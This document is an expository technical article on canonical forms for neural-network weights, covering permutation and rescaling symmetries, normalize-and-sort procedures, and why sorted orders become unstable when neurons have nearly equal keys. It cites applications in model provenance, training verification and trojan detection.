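# Canonical forms for neural network weights and why they fail near degenerate neurons

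## Function-preserving changes to weights, and what a canonical form is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the network's output for each input. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function, so two networks with the same function may show no resemblance when their weights are compared one by one.

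A canonical form, or standard gauge, is a fixed rule for rewriting the weights so that all weight settings related by function-preserving changes come out the same. Reducing fractions to lowest terms is a similar rule. It turns 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 into 1/2, so two fractions can be tested for equality by reducing both. The rule for networks is more elaborate, and at some weight settings a tiny change in the weights makes its result jump. How the rule works and where it fails both depend on which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

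### A hidden layer and an attention head

A small network with one hidden layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

f(x) = V·relu(Wx + b).

W and V are matrices, that is, rectangular tables of weights, and b is a list of constants called biases. Each row of W belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the inputs by the weights in its row, adds up the products and adds its bias. The function relu (short for rectified linear unit) keeps the sum if it is positive and puts zero in its place if it is not. The matching column of V holds the neuron's outgoing weights, which set how much it adds to each output. With w_i for row i of W and v_i for column i of V, the same formula reads

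f(x) = v_1·relu(w_1·x + b_1) + v_2·relu(w_2·x + b_2) + …

Other networks replace relu with another activation function, such as tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1) or GELU (a smooth function similar to relu).

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate such layers with attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The text enters as a matrix Z with one row of numbers per token (a word or a piece of one). An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. In the notation of Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, slightly condensed, a head computes

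softmax(Z W_Q W_Kᵀ Zᵀ / √d_k) · Z W_V W_O

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and d_k is the number of columns of W_Q. The part inside the brackets gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the shares decide how much of each position's value goes where. The layer adds up the results of its heads.

In this formula, the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For given scores, the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through the value-output product W_V W_O. Changing the individual matrices therefore leaves the output unchanged as long as both products stay the same.

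### The list of symmetry transformations

A symmetry transformation is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known ones. Those that matter for neurons and heads are these:

| Change | Compensating change | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons: the rows of W and the entries of b | Reorder the columns of V the same way | Any activation that is the same for every neuron |
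| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 | Divide its outgoing weights by c | relu, leaky relu |
| Flip the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias | Flip the sign of its outgoing weights | tanh |
| Replace W_Q by W_Q A, with A invertible | Replace W_K by W_K (Aᵀ)⁻¹ | Heads without rotary positions; a narrower choice of A with them |
| Replace W_V by W_V B, with B invertible | Replace W_O by B⁻¹ W_O | Any head of the form above |
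| Reorder the heads of a layer | Reorder their blocks in the output matrix | Any attention layer with several heads |

Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, does not change the network's function, because the next layer sums their contributions, and the order of a sum's terms does not matter. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of possible orderings for a whole network as the product of the factorials of its layer widths. A single layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings.

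Rescaling preserves a relu network's function because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for positive c. With the factors in a diagonal matrix D, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the cancellation as V D⁻¹ relu(DWx + Db) = V D⁻¹ D relu(Wx + b). GELU lacks this property, so the same rescaling changes what a neuron computes. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked, for each activation σ, which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that applying A before σ equals applying B after it. For relu, these are exactly the reorderings combined with positive rescalings. For GELU and the sigmoid, only reorderings qualify, so the right rule for checking a model depends on its activation function.

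In the attention rows of the table, the inserted matrices cancel: W_Q A (W_K (Aᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. This gives much more freedom than rescaling. With d_k = 128, A has 16,384 entries, and nearly every choice of them makes A invertible. But many language models, including LLaMA, encode positions by placing a rotation in the middle of the query-key product that depends on the distance between two tokens. A must then commute with that rotation. Fernandez and colleagues restrict A to a block-diagonal matrix of 2 × 2 blocks that each rotate and scale, which leaves 128 free numbers. The rotation is not applied to the values, so B stays unrestricted.

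Transformers also allow a few function-preserving changes outside single layers and heads. Every layer reads from and writes to the same list of numbers for each token, and one can reorder the entries of that list by making the same reordering in every matrix of the model. More generally, Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, must undergo the same change. One can also rescale the constants of a normalization layer and undo this in the linear layer that follows. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same row of numbers to every row of the weights that feed a final softmax changes all scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same.

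### Two neurons in numbers

In this example, a ReLU network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron has incoming weights (3, 4), bias −1 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weights (1, −1), bias 2 and outgoing weight 5. For the input (1, 2), the neurons' sums are 3 + 8 − 1 = 10 and 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the output is 2·10 + 5·1 = 25.

Swapping the two neurons changes the rows of W to (1, −1) and (3, 4), the biases to 2 and −1, and the outgoing weights to 5 and 2. The output is still 5·1 + 2·10 = 25. We can instead keep the original order, double the incoming weights and bias of the neuron with weights (3, 4), and halve its outgoing weight. Its incoming weights become (6, 8), its bias −2, and its outgoing weight 1. Its sum is then 20, so it contributes 20 as before, and the output is again 25.

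The swap alone moves the weights a long way. The Euclidean distance between the network's eight numbers before and after the swap is 9.7, although both versions compute the same function. A network whose weights are all zero is closer to the original, at a distance of 7.8.

The factor in a relu rescaling must be positive. For example, at the input (−1, 0), the neuron with weights (3, 4) has the sum −4, which relu turns into 0, and the network's output is 5. Rescaling this neuron by −1 flips all its signs, so its sum becomes 4, its outgoing weight becomes −2, and the output falls to −3. With tanh, the same flip would leave the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

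### Orbits and canonical forms

The orbit of a weight setting θ is the set of all weight settings that symmetry transformations can reach from it. For the two-neuron network, the orbit consists of two separate sheets, one for each order of the neurons, and changing the two scale factors moves the weights in two directions along a sheet. Every weight setting lies in exactly one orbit because symmetry transformations can be undone and combined. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, call the set of all orbits the quotient space. A canonical form picks one weight setting to represent each orbit.

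A rule c that takes weights to weights is a canonical form if it meets two conditions:

1. The result c(θ) lies in the orbit of θ.
2. Every member of the orbit gives the same result: if θ′ lies in the orbit of θ, then c(θ′) = c(θ).

Both conditions are necessary. A rule that set all weights to zero would give every member of an orbit the same result, but that result would no longer be the same network. A rule that left the weights unchanged would stay in the orbit but would be useless for comparison. If both conditions hold, two networks lie in the same orbit exactly when their canonical forms agree. If the forms agree, the common result lies in both orbits, and distinct orbits don't overlap, so the two orbits are the same.

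*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) already uses such a rule, which first makes the weights as small as rescaling allows and then sorts the neurons. The canonical representation in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) does not meet the definition. It fixes the scale by making each neuron's incoming weights a vector of length 1, and chooses the order by aligning every network to one reference network. The scaling is exact, but the alignment methods find only approximate solutions, so two reordered copies of one network can still get different representations.

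An orbit can also be smaller than the set of all weights that compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under stated conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. In relu networks, a single neuron relu(ax + b) gives zero everywhere both for a = 0, b = 0 and for a = 0, b = −1, but no rescaling turns one into the other. Redundant neurons are a common source of such cases. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which wider relu networks were more likely to have no hidden symmetries of this kind, and deeper ones were less likely. Two networks with the same canonical form therefore compute the same function, but networks with different canonical forms lie in different orbits and may still compute the same function.

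### Exact copies and disturbed copies

So far every copy has been exact. Copies found in practice have usually also undergone a disturbance, a small change to the weights that is not a symmetry transformation. Fernandez and colleagues tested four kinds on LLaMA models: random noise, quantization (storing each weight in a few bits), pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and fine-tuning (a short further round of training).

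Rounding can change a network's output even when a change to the weights is meant to preserve it. Reordering neurons only moves numbers, but rescaling by 1/3 turns the example's weights (3, 4) and bias −1 into 1, 1.333… and −0.333…, with outgoing weight 6. Rounded to one decimal, these are 1.0, 1.3 and −0.3, so the neuron contributes 19.8 instead of 20 and the network's output is 24.8. Computers keep more digits but still round, and a general invertible matrix between query and key will leave rounding errors in nearly every entry.

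If g is the symmetry transformation and ε the disturbance, the copy has the weights g·θ + ε. Each transformation in the table acts linearly on the weights, which gives

c(g·θ + ε) = c(g·(θ + g⁻¹·ε)) = c(θ + g⁻¹·ε).

The canonical form thus removes the effect of g and leaves a slightly altered version of the original weights. The size of the alteration depends on g. For example, if someone divided a neuron's incoming weights by 100 before rounding them, undoing the division multiplies the rounding errors by 100.

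The main question is then whether a small change to θ causes only a small change in c(θ). Reducing fractions to lowest terms shows that it may not. For example, 1/3 and 333/1000 are both in lowest terms and differ by only about 0.0003, but their numerators and denominators are very different. Canonical forms for networks behave much better at most weights. But a small change to θ can still change c(θ) greatly at degenerate weights, where the rule has no unique answer, and at weights close to them.

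A checker can still recognise a perturbed copy of a model if it has the original and a short list of the function-preserving changes that may have been applied. Fernandez and colleagues gave each block of a model one of 256 chosen reorderings and later looked for the one that brought the original closest to the copy. Using the full matrices, they recovered 99.6% of the choices after adding noise of standard deviation 1.0, and all of them after quantization to 3 bits. A canonical form must be computed from each model separately, without such a list or access to the other model.

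### Who has a use for it

People who trace where a model came from want a canonical form because a leaked or relabelled copy need not match its source number by number. In Fernandez and colleagues' setting, the provider gives each customer a copy with its own reorderings and rescalings, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer. Fernandez and colleagues concede that a customer who knows the method can apply changes of the same kind without harming the model, after which the provider can tell that the model is an unauthorised copy but not who leaked it. A canonical form helps the provider show that the model is a copy, but it also erases the customer's mark, which is only a choice of member within the orbit. It should have the opposite effect on ownership marks written into the weights by training, because reordering neurons can hide such a mark from a checker who reads it at fixed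 places, and a standard order would restore it. A third use is checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model, where the weights are only part of the evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations using thousands of AI chips confidentially declare their model weights, training data, training code and intermediate results. A verifier would then check a declared training run by re-running parts of it. The verifier would randomly sample pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), repeat the training between them, and see whether the result approximately matches the declared one. Further tests would have to rule out records that someone made up without doing the training, and the report leaves open which tests would suffice. Baker and colleagues also warn that forbidden weights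 could be hidden in harmless-looking output of a computing cluster, which is why they propose collecting data on what happens inside the cluster. They list identifying possibly obfuscated weights among the unsolved problems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also relies on a registry of training transcripts, with checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds, and on partial re-running in a data center that all sides trust. It uses the weights to show that the model under evaluation is the one that was trained or deployed. Secure hardware would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the weights and code in each setting, and an inspector would compare the two. To show whether one model is a derivative of another with only a few changes, it turns to cryptographically secure audit trails, a tamper-resistant version history that the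 developer keeps. A hash match is strong evidence of identity, but swapping two neurons changes the hash completely. Hashing canonical forms instead would fix this for exact reorderings, but it would not survive a disturbance, because changing one digit of the canonical form also changes the hash completely. This idea follows from how hashes work and is not taken from either report.

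## Fixing the scale and order of neurons in a layer

A canonical form for a ReLU network must fix both the scale of each hidden neuron and the order of the neurons in each layer. It fixes the scales first because rescaling a neuron changes most of the numbers one might sort by, while reordering a layer does not change any neuron's scale.

### Normalizing from the input to the output

Suppose the network has weight matrices W¹, W², …, Wᴸ and biases b¹, …, bᴸ, and layer L produces the output. The checker goes through the hidden layers from layer 1 to layer L − 1 and treats every neuron in three steps:

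1. Compute the length of its incoming weights w and bias b taken together, n = √(‖w‖² + b²), where ‖w‖ (the norm of w) is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
2. Divide w and b by n.
3. Multiply the neuron's outgoing weights v, which form a column of the next layer's matrix, by n.

Step 3 compensates for step 2, so the network's function stays the same. Suppose we multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide v by c. The length becomes cn. Dividing cw by cn gives w/n, and multiplying v/c by cn gives nv. These are the same results as for the original weights, so they do not depend on c.

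In a network with several hidden layers, a single pass is enough if the checker normalizes the layers in order from input to output. Step 3 changes one entry in each row of the next matrix, and so changes the lengths of the neurons there. If the checker normalized layer 2 before layer 1, normalizing layer 1 would undo the normalization of layer 2.

The rows of the last layer are not normalized. No later layer could absorb a factor taken out of them, so dividing a row by its length would change the network's output. The last layer also absorbs the factors from all the earlier layers.

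Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use this procedure and credit it to Neyshabur and colleagues (2015). They mention the norm of the weights but not the bias. Leaving the bias out also works, since rescaling multiplies ‖w‖ by the same c, but it gives different numbers, so two checkers must use the same convention. With either convention, the division fails if the length is zero.

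Other networks need small changes to the rule. A GELU network has no free scales, so the checker can go straight to sorting. In a tanh network only each neuron's sign is free, and the checker can choose the sign that makes the bias positive. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, each filter takes the place of a neuron. Batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's sum with stored means and variances, adds one free scale per neuron by Laurent and colleagues' count, and the checker has to fix those too. Layers joined by residual connections have to share one order and one set of scales, so sorting them separately would break the network.

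### Three neurons and a disguised copy

The following ReLU network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The letters A, B and C label the neurons for the reader, and a checker's input contains only the numbers. A copy of the network lists the neurons in the order B, C, A, with the incoming weights and bias of A multiplied by 4, those of B by 2 and those of C by ½.

| Neuron | Original: weights; bias; outgoing | Copy: weights; bias; outgoing | Both after normalizing |
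|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2); −2; (3, 4) | (4, 8); −8; (0.75, 1) | (1/3, 2/3); −2/3; (9, 12) |
| B | (6, −2); 3; (1, 0) | (12, −4); 6; (0.5, 0) | (6/7, −2/7); 3/7; (7, 0) |
| C | (−4, 4); 7; (0, −2) | (−2, 2); 3.5; (0, −4) | (−4/9, 4/9); 7/9; (0, −18) |

For neuron A, the original length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Dividing by 3 gives weights (1/3, 2/3) and bias −2/3, and the outgoing weights become 3·(3, 4) = (9, 12). In the copy, the length is √(16 + 64 + 64) = 12, and the outgoing weights become 12·(0.75, 1), which is again (9, 12). For the input (1, 1), the original, the copy and the normalized network all output (10, −10).

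The two normalized networks contain the same three neurons in different orders. Sorting the neurons by the length of their outgoing weight vectors, largest first, gives C (18), A (15), B (7) in both networks. All fifteen numbers then match, so the Euclidean distance between the original and the copy is 0, down from 25.6 before the procedure.

### The choice of sort key

The length of the incoming weights cannot be used to sort the neurons. After normalization it equals 1 for every neuron, and before normalization it can be set to any positive value by rescaling. Sorting by this length gives the order C (9), B (7), A (3) in the original and B (14), A (12), C (4.5) in the copy. The raw outgoing length also changes with rescaling, and sorting by it gives A, C, B for the original and C, A, B for the copy.

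The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing lengths does not change under rescaling, because the factor c cancels. For A, it is 3·5 = 15 in the original and 12·1.25 = 15 in the copy. This product is the outgoing length after normalization.

With more hidden layers, the checker has to normalize the whole network before sorting any neurons, because rescaling the next layer can change the order of their outgoing lengths. Suppose two neurons send the weights (1, 3) and (2, 1) to neurons p and q in the next layer. Their outgoing lengths are 3.2 and 2.2. Multiplying all of p's incoming weights by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 to compensate, turns these weights into (10, 3) and (20, 1). The lengths become 10.4 and 20.0, which reverses the order.

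According to Laurent and colleagues, Pourzanjani and colleagues (2017) sorted neurons by their biases. This fails in layers without biases, and designers often leave biases out when batch normalization follows. Laurent and colleagues therefore sort by each neuron's first weight, which in a convolutional layer is the top-left weight of the filter for the first input channel. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) uses a lexicographic key, which is compared entry by entry like words in a dictionary. The key consists of the incoming weights, then the bias, then a summary of the outgoing weights. The summary must not depend on the order of the outgoing weights, because the next layer is still unsorted at that point. The norm of the outgoing weights or a sorted list of them would work.

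| Key, after normalization | Order in the example, largest first | Does it depend on the order of the previous layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming length | None, since all are 1 | No |
| Outgoing length | C, A, B | No |
| Bias | C, B, A | No |
| First incoming weight | B, A, C | Yes |
| Largest incoming weight | B, A, C | No |
| Lexicographic key | B, A, C | Yes |

Sorting by any key in the table except the incoming length gives a canonical form, provided no two neurons tie. Different keys give different forms, so comparing two networks only makes sense if both are sorted by the same key.

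The last column determines whether the checker can sort each layer separately. Say a neuron in the second layer has the weights 0.6 and −0.8 from two neurons in the first. Its first weight is 0.6, but it becomes −0.8 if the two first-layer neurons swap places. Its largest weight is 0.6 either way. With the first weight or the lexicographic key, the checker must therefore sort the layers in sequence from the input, as Sverdlov and colleagues do, and apply each new order to the next weight matrix before computing its keys. This works because the network's inputs have a fixed order. But a wrong order in one layer changes the keys in the next, so an error can spread through the rest of the network. With the bias or the outgoing length, the checker can sort every layer separately.

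The lexicographic key contains much more information about each neuron than a single number does. Two neurons tie only if their incoming weights, biases and summaries of outgoing weights all agree. But the first entry still decides nearly every comparison, so the key is as sensitive to a small change in that entry as the first weight alone would be.

Laurent and colleagues also tested how stable the order is during training. They compared the sorted orders at successive steps using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Of the statistics they tried, the largest weight seemed to give the most stable order. In a network of 392 weights trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the order seldom changed. In a ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier, it changed a lot during the phases with a high learning rate (when each training step moves the weights far) and settled towards the end. The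 neurons in two checkpoints from early in one training run may therefore be sorted into different orders, even though each neuron has moved only a little.

### Making the weights as small as possible

Another way to fix the scales, besides normalizing, is to choose the ones that minimize the sum of all squared weights. With one hidden layer, a neuron rescaled by c contributes c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c² to the sum. This is smallest at c² = ‖v‖/‖w‖, where the incoming and outgoing lengths are equal. For neuron A, c is 1.50 and both lengths become 3.34. With biases left out, as in Laurent and colleagues' definition, the example's squared weights add up to 107 originally, 600 after normalization, and 57.6 at the minimum.

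With several hidden layers, the best scale for a neuron depends on the scales of the neurons it connects to. If neuron j feeds neuron i, rescaling both turns the weight W between them into W·λᵢ/λⱼ. Writing λ = eᵘ makes the squared weight W²·e^(2uᵢ − 2uⱼ), which is a convex function of the u's. Laurent and colleagues prove that the sum of these terms has exactly one minimum, as long as no neuron's scale can keep reducing the sum by growing forever or shrinking toward zero. A standard solver can find this minimum. They call this method scalable but slower and harder to interpret than normalizing, and they normalize when they have large numbers of networks.

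At the minimum, the incoming length is no longer the same for all neurons, so we can sort by it again. In the example, the order is C (3.36), A (3.34), B (2.51). This is the same order that outgoing length gives, but C is now only barely ahead of A.

Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalizes the sum of squared weights and so pushes a network towards the minimum, but training may not reach it. Laurent and colleagues trained many copies of their small MNIST network with weight decay and compared each with its minimum, and none had reached it. The scales of a trained network therefore depend partly on how it happened to be trained, and a checker cannot assume that they are already in a standard form.

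Laurent and colleagues prove that reordering the neurons and then training by stochastic gradient descent on the same batches gives the same weights as training first and reordering afterwards. This is not true of rescaling, even without weight decay. If the incoming weights are c times as large, their gradient is c times smaller, so a training step moves them by 1/c of the original step, but they would have to move by c times the original step to stay a rescaled copy. A verifier who re-runs training, as described earlier, should therefore start from the checkpoint exactly as the developer declared it, and normalize only the two end results before comparing them.

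### Separately trained networks

A canonical form is guaranteed to give matching weights only for rescaled or reordered copies of one network. Most published uses involve networks from separate training runs, which do not lie in one orbit. Sorting the neurons can still help with these networks. Laurent and colleagues show that if the starting weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, training is equally likely to leave the neurons in any order. Without sorting, a program that reads weights by position will then encounter similar neurons in random places.

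In *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box*, Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) trained small image classifiers from the same or different starting weights and measured the Euclidean distance between corresponding layers. Randomly reordering the filters in a network's 20-filter first layer moved that layer by 11.8. The first layer of a second network, trained from different starting weights but with the same data and other random choices, was 12.1 away. With the same starting weights, the distance was only 5.2, even though the training images, their order and the remaining random choices all differed. Networks with the same starting weights therefore keep most of their neurons in place, so sorting should help them little.

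Results on trojan detection largely agree. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger in the input sets off. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to separate clean from poisoned models by their weights alone. To make the classifier independent of neuron order, they flattened each weight matrix into a list and sorted the list. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

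| Models | Start of training | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, Cityscapes | One pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, Cityscapes | One pretrained model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
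| Vision transformer, Cityscapes | One pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Huster and colleagues describe the drop in score from sorting fine-tuned models as slight, but two of the three drops in the table are close to 0.2. They suggest that fine-tuned models already represent things in a common way, and that sorting destroys some of that information. On the competition's test server, sorting made no difference in two rounds with fine-tuned image models, but it lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81 in a round with question-answering models. It also did not help in two rounds with game-playing and control agents, although these had started from random weights. The score stayed at 1.00 in one round and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 in the other.

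Sorting all the weights in a matrix gives an invariant, a quantity that reordering the neurons leaves unchanged. It does not give a canonical form, because it discards which weight belongs to which neuron, so networks that compute different functions can have the same sorted list. Sorting also does not remove the scales of individual neurons. Huster and colleagues divide each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries, which removes one scale factor per matrix, but ReLU allows one per neuron. This may not matter for their purpose, since nobody had disguised the models. They also tried sorting along particular dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the models with one another, but none of these reliably beat sorting the whole matrix.

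In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a property of the whole training set from a model's weights, such as the proportion of men and women in it. The attacker trains many models on data with and without the property, then trains a classifier to tell their weights apart. Ganju and colleagues proposed two ways to handle the random order of neurons in these models. One sorts the neurons by their weights, and the other uses a classifier that treats each layer as an unordered set. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the set-based classifier raised the attack's success significantly. As a defence, Ganju and colleagues suggested rescaling the neurons before publishing a model. Stock and colleagues object that this works only with relu and leaky relu. An attacker can also undo the rescaling by normalizing, because rescaled copies of a network normalize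 to the same weights, which is also why normalization is useful to a checker.

Sorting was less successful when Cretu and colleagues tried it for a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It did not bring their separately trained models closer together or improve the attack. Aligning one model's neurons directly with the other's did bring the models closer. Separately trained networks may contain similar neurons with different ranks. If one network has a few extra neurons near the top of the order, all the neurons below them shift down, and sorting pairs up the wrong ones. An alignment method can match neurons regardless of rank, but it needs both models at once.

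Laurent and colleagues also got mixed results when they used a standard form to study the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weight settings given the training data. The posterior contains every network once for each possible order of its neurons. In a toy case with 10,000 networks of two hidden neurons, the main peak appeared twice in a plot of the output weights, and normalizing and sorting removes this duplication. They then trained 1,000 networks per task and measured how far several approximations of the posterior that take less computation lay from them, with and without the symmetries. For MNIST, removing the symmetries lowered the distance for seven of nine approximations. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, it raised the distance for eight of nine, in one case from 5.7 to 7.0. For TinyImageNet, which has larger images in 200 classes, it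 lowered the distance for five of seven.

Sverdlov and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much a canonical order helps a program that reads weights. Each small network in their data stores one image by computing the image's value at any given position, and the task is to identify what the image shows from the weights alone. They gave the weights to an ordinary network, once unchanged and once in canonical order, and compared both with DWSNet, an architecture whose output by design does not depend on neuron order. They used 55,000 stored images for training and 10,000 for testing, and averaged accuracy over three runs.

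| Model | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary network, canonical order | 31.1% | 40.0% |
| DWSNet | 86.7% | 65.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so the ordinary network learned almost nothing from the raw weights. The gain in the second row is due to the neuron order alone, because both versions had the same architecture and neither saw reordered copies during training. The remaining gap to DWSNet is harder to explain, since DWSNet differs from the ordinary network in other ways besides being unaffected by neuron order. Sverdlov and colleagues expected this ranking because, in their theory, a canonical form that jumps when the weights change slightly can lose much of the benefit of removing the symmetry.

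## When neurons have nearly equal sort keys

Sorting gives a canonical form as long as no two neurons have the same key. A wide layer may meet this condition and still contain many pairs of neurons with almost equal keys. If a disturbance such as rounding slightly shifts the keys and pushes two close ones past each other, the neurons swap places in the sorted layer, and the canonical form jumps although the network has hardly changed.

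### How large the gaps must be

Suppose a disturbance moves each key by at most D. In the worst case, the larger of two neighbouring keys in the sorted order falls by D and the smaller rises by D, which shrinks the gap between them by 2D. The order is therefore certain to survive if and only if every gap between neighbours exceeds 2D. Checking neighbours is enough because keys further apart in the order have gaps at least as large. If some gap is smaller than 2D, a disturbance within the limit can reverse that pair by moving each key towards the other by slightly more than half the gap.

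In the three-neuron example of the previous section, the outgoing lengths after normalization were 18, 15 and 7. The smallest gap is 3, so the order stays the same as long as every key changes by less than 1.5. Under the rule that makes the weights as small as possible, the incoming lengths of the same neurons are 3.364, 3.344 and 2.515. The smallest gap is 0.020, so the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if every key changes by less than 0.01.

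This is a worst-case condition. If fine-tuning raises all keys by the same amount, however large, their order stays the same. How far a key moves also depends on how the checker computes it. If the key is a single weight, it moves as far as that weight does. If it is the length of a vector of m weights and each weight moves by at most e, the length can move by up to e√m, which is 64e for 4,096 weights. It moves that far only when all the changes line up with the vector, and random, independent changes with standard deviation e typically move it by about e.

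Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, prove a theorem with the same factor of two. They study a server that keeps its model secret while computing the model's linear layers on encrypted inputs. The client decrypts each layer's output, applies relu and returns the result for the next layer. To hide its weights, the server shuffles the outputs, and the encryption adds noise. A client that sends an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere receives one column of the weight matrix (plus the biases), shuffled and noisy. The true values lie on a grid whose spacing γ the client knows. Kim and Lee prove that if the noise stays below Δ and γ is at least 2Δ, the client can recover the sorted column exactly by rounding each value to the nearest grid point and sorting the results.

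They also prove that this condition is tight. Suppose the noise can exceed half a grid step, and the client receives a value 0.6 steps above one grid point. The true value may be that grid point with noise of +0.6 steps, or the next one up with noise of −0.4 steps. The client sees the same number in both cases, so no deterministic method can always be right. When the condition held, the method made no errors on the 21 convolutional layers of a small image classifier or in simulations on 600 convolutional layers from eight larger ones.

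The theorem is about weights on a grid, where different values are at least γ apart, whereas two neuron keys can be arbitrarily close. Swapping equal weights also leaves a list of numbers unchanged, but each neuron key decides the place of a whole row and a whole column. Kim and Lee's proofs also use the fact that if no value in a list moves by more than e, no entry of the sorted list moves by more than e. The sorted list of a layer's keys is therefore stable even when neurons swap, and only the assignment of neurons to ranks jumps.

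### How many near-ties a layer contains

Suppose a layer has n neurons whose keys are independent draws from a probability density f. There are about n²/2 pairs of neurons. If the first key of a pair is x, the second lies within a small distance d of it with probability of about 2d·f(x), because the interval around x has width 2d. Averaging over x gives 2d·∫f², where ∫f² is the integral of the squared density. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

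number of pairs within d ≈ n²·d·∫f².

For keys spread evenly over an interval of length 1, ∫f² is 1. This case agrees with a limit that *On the number of gaps of sequences with Poissonian Pair Correlations* (2019) uses for random points, in which about 2sN ordered pairs among N points lie within s/N of each other, or sN if each pair is counted once.

For a normal density with standard deviation σ, ∫f² is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.282/σ. With σ = 0.1 and n = 4,096, about 47,300,000·d pairs lie within d of each other, which is about 47 pairs for d = 0.000001.

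The same count of close pairs also gives the smallest gap. *Finite-Aperture Planar Fluid Antenna Array* (2026) works this out for antennas placed at random in a plane. The smallest distance exceeds r exactly when no pair is closer than r. The number of close pairs approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, so the chance of no close pair is about e raised to minus the expected number. For keys on a line, the chance that the smallest gap exceeds d is about e^(−47,300,000·d), and the average smallest gap is about 0.00000002.

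32-bit numbers cannot represent a gap this small between keys near 1, because they are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1 and 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below it. If the keys are centred on 1, rounding them to 32 bits leaves about two pairs exactly equal on average. Many sorting programs leave equal items in the order in which they arrived, so two copies that differ only in the order of their neurons can get different canonical forms. The last digit of a calculated length can also depend on the order in which the program adds the squares. Calculating the keys in 64 bits almost always solves both problems, because the spacing near 1 is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. It does not help if the key is itself a stored 32-bit weight or bias, in which case the checker needs a second key to break ties.

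No such precaution helps against real noise. Suppose each key receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.0001. The noise in two keys then differs by 0.000113 on average, and about 5,340 pairs have a gap between their keys smaller than the difference in their noise. The noise widens the gap in half of these pairs and reverses the order of the other half, about 2,670 pairs.

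Only 0.03% of the layer's 8.4 million pairs of neurons change order, so Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Laurent and colleagues used to track sorted orders during training, would be 0.999. But about six in ten neurons end up at a different rank, because neighbouring keys in the middle of the distribution are only about 0.00006 apart, which is less than the noise. Two sorted layers therefore can't necessarily be compared row by row, even if their rank correlation is close to 1.

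The problem grows quickly with the width of the layer:

| Neurons in the layer | Pairs within 0.000001 | Average smallest gap | Pairs inverted by noise of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.00009 | 0.7 |
| 512 | 0.7 | 0.000001 | 42 |
| 4,096 | 47 | 0.00000002 | 2,670 |
| 16,384 | 757 | 0.000000001 | 42,700 |

These figures assume independent keys with a normal density of standard deviation 0.1. The normal shape matters little. Among all densities f with a given standard deviation, the lowest possible ∫f² is only 5% below the normal one, so another shape could reduce the 47 pairs to no fewer than 45, while a more sharply peaked density would give more. Independence matters more, because training adjusts all neurons of a layer together and could in principle spread their keys out or bunch them up. The count of inverted pairs also assumes that the noise is independent across neurons,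 which may be reasonable for rounding but less so for fine-tuning.

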